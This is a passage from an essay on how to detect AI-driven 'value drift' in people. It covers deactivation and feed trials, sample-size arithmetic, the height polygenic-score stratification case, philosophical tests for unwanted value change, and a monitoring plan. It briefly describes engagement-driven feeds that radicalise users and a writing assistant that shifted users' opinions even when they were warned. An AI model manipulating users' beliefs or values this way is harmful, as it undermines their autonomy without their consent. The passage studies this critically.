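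A larger team ran a similar experiment before the 2020 election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram by 0.04, compared with people who left for only one week. This time the effects on polarisation were close to zero.

These trials showed that researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to stop using a popular platform and measure effects well below 0.1 SD. The result on polarisation did not reappear, which shows why a single trial isn't enough.

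The trials, though, measured the wrong things for too short a time to detect value drift. They tracked mood, knowledge and political opinions, but none tested whether people became more fearful, aggressive or sociable. All the participants were adults who had used the platforms for years, so six weeks away might not undo earlier effects. Their friends also stayed online, so the trials could not show what would happen if a whole school or town left.

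Deactivation also removes everything at once, including messages from friends. In an experiment published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues isolated the effect of ranking by switching a random group of Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds for three months. People spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not change significantly. This design tests AI curation much more directly than deactivation does, and a longer version that measures temperament would be valuable.

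### How many people a study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual threshold for significance, a study needs about

n ≈ 15.7/d²

people in each group. The number comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the threshold and 0.84 the 80% chance. A difference of 0.40 SD, like the fall in conscientiousness, needs only about 100 people per group. A difference of 0.05 SD needs about 6,300. At 0.002 SD, the average change per generation in some ancient genetic scores, the study needs about 3.9 million.

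Measuring everyone before the experiment reduces the number of people needed. If earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.7, researchers can subtract what the first score predicts from the later score and need only about half as many people, or 3,200 per group to detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations.

If only half of the people offered an AI tutor use it, the average effect halves and the study needs four times as many participants. Randomising whole schools also increases the number needed, because pupils in one school resemble each other. If 2% of the variation in a trait lies between schools and each school has 200 pupils in the study, the study needs about five times as many pupils. Detecting a 0.05 SD effect would then take roughly 31,000 pupils, or about 160 schools, in each group. That is feasible, because up to 450,000 children are due to receive the British tutors.

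A larger sample doesn't correct a biased comparison. A survey with 3.9 million respondents per group could detect a difference of 0.002 standard deviations, but a tiny change in who answered would also produce a difference that small.

### Siblings and the height case

Genetic studies are especially prone to this problem because a polygenic score can add up thousands of small errors along with the real effects. From 2012, several research groups reported that natural selection had made northern Europeans genetically taller than southern Europeans. Average polygenic scores for height rose from south to north more steeply than chance could explain. Height was the clearest example of selection on a trait influenced by many genes.

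Berg, Harpak and colleagues recalculated the scores in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (2019). Most earlier work relied on a collection of 79 studies covering about 253,000 people of European ancestry. When the researchers instead used UK Biobank, where most participants have similar British ancestry, the south-to-north gradient disappeared, and a separate sign of recent selection for height in Britain became much weaker.

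The likely cause was population stratification, in which groups within a sample differ in both ancestry and surroundings. Suppose northern Europeans are taller partly because of their diet. Any variant that is more common in the north will then seem to make people slightly taller. These errors are tiny but all point in the same direction, so a score built from thousands of variants will be higher in the north even if selection never acted on height.

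Comparing siblings avoids this problem because they have the same ancestry, and chance decides which of their parents' variants each one inherits. If siblings with a particular variant tend to be taller than those without it, differences between regions can't be the reason. A study of siblings had seemed to confirm the height gradient, but its data contained a computing error that left stratification in. The gradient vanished from the corrected version too. Berg and colleagues show that the evidence for a strong effect of selection on height no longer holds, but not that selection never affected height.

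Researchers can look for selection on temperament today by testing whether the sibling with the higher score for a trait such as sociability has more children. Comparing siblings removes the effect of the home they grew up in, but the samples are smaller. Berg and colleagues had about 35,000 people in their sibling analysis and 337,000 in their main British one.

Time is a harder limit. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* (Mikhailova, 2023) describes counting children once women are over 45 and men are over 55, because people who postpone parenthood otherwise look childless. A woman who is 20 in 2026 will turn 45 in 2051, and a man of the same age will turn 55 in 2061. Researchers could learn earlier whether AI companions or dating systems affect who becomes a parent by 30, but that may only show who is postponing parenthood.

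### When the judge has changed too

A good study could find that AI has made people care less about independence. Asking them whether they mind may not settle whether this change is bad, because people who care less about independence will also care less about having lost it. The definition of value drift doesn't settle it either, because a shift that nobody chose could still be an improvement.

One test, prior endorsement, is whether people would have approved of the change beforehand. Researchers can record the answer before a trial starts, when AI has had less chance to influence it. But the test rejects any change that people's earlier values opposed, even a good one. Most people who defended slavery, for example, would not have endorsed becoming abolitionists. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem in recommenders that serve only a user's original preferences, which can keep a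 conspiracy theorist from changing his mind.

A second test is how the change came about. The philosopher John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. Someone persuaded by a good argument can usually learn how it happened and keep the belief, but someone whose feed showed them infuriating posts because anger raised engagement may feel used on learning this. The test can fail if the influence is thorough enough to make people approve of the process too. Children can't judge the process at the time, whether it is a feed or an ordinary upbringing.

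The third test concerns adaptive preferences, a term associated with the philosopher Jon Elster, who illustrates it with the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen gives an example from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, just after the Bengal famine. Widows were far less likely than widowers to describe their health as poor, although they were among the most deprived people in the region. A lonely man who says he prefers chatbots to friends may likewise have adapted to having no friends. Researchers could test this by giving him a real chance to meet people and seeing whether he still prefers chatbots. Some adaptation is healthy, though, as when an injured runner learns to love swimming.

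The tests often disagree:

| Change | Endorsed beforehand? | Acceptable process? | Free of adaptation to lost options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shy man asks an AI coach to make him more outgoing, and it works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A father who condemned gay relationships accepts them after his son comes out | No | Yes | Yes |
| A feed turns a man into a conspiracy theorist because that raises engagement | No | No | Yes |
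| A woman stops wanting human company after her friends withdraw into chatbots | No | Unclear | No |

The father is a difficult case for anyone who treats every unplanned change in values as damage. Many people regard the growing acceptance of same-sex relationships as moral progress, and can give reasons that don't assume the result is good. People learned more about gay men and lesbians, often from someone they knew, and began to consider interests they had ignored. But each generation tends to see its own values as an improvement, so the belief that a change is progress is, by itself, weak evidence that it is.

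For AI, the process test is probably the most useful of the three, because it doesn't require assuming that the old values were right. It is also practical, since researchers can tell people how a system influenced them and see whether they stand by the result. Disclosure won't work perfectly, since warning people about a biased writing assistant did not stop it from shifting their opinions. Recording people's hopes before a trial and restoring lost options afterward would catch some of what disclosure misses.

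### A monitoring plan

A country that wanted to know whether AI was changing its people could start with a panel of 20,000 recruited by postal address, adding 3,000 ten-year-olds every year. The organisers would choose a few outcomes in advance, such as fearfulness, reactive aggression, sociability, the value placed on independence, and comfort with AI. Every year they would:

- ask the same questions, test whether the questions had kept their meaning, and interview a random tenth of the panel in person
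- collect ratings from friends or relatives, and behavioural tests from a smaller group
- log AI use, with consent, including how much of what people saw an AI system had chosen
- split any shift into people changing, replacement, and a changed mix of respondents.

Alongside the panel, a lottery would decide which schools received AI tutors first. A separate trial would randomly assign willing adults to a year without ranked feeds or AI companions and follow them for another year. Genetic researchers would compare siblings' scores and family sizes every ten years, without expecting an answer before mid-century.

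The organisers should publish in advance what would count as drift. A reasonable standard would be an average score that departs from its earlier trend by at least 0.1 standard deviations over five years. The shift should appear in behaviour and friends' ratings as well as self-descriptions, and it should be larger where a lottery or rollout brought more AI. It should also persist when companies redesign their systems; otherwise it may be a response to one product.

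Failing to find an effect is not enough to rule out drift, because small studies often miss real effects. The whole margin of error should lie within limits too small to matter, such as 0.05 SD in either direction. If AI truly has no effect, a trial needs about 8,400 people per group for an 80% chance of a result that precise, or roughly half that with good baseline measurements. A trial of scattered individuals could still miss a change that spreads through culture, because the change would also reach people who don't use AI. The strongest evidence against drift would be that children had changed by the same amount by age eighteen in whole schools or regions that adopted AI years apart.
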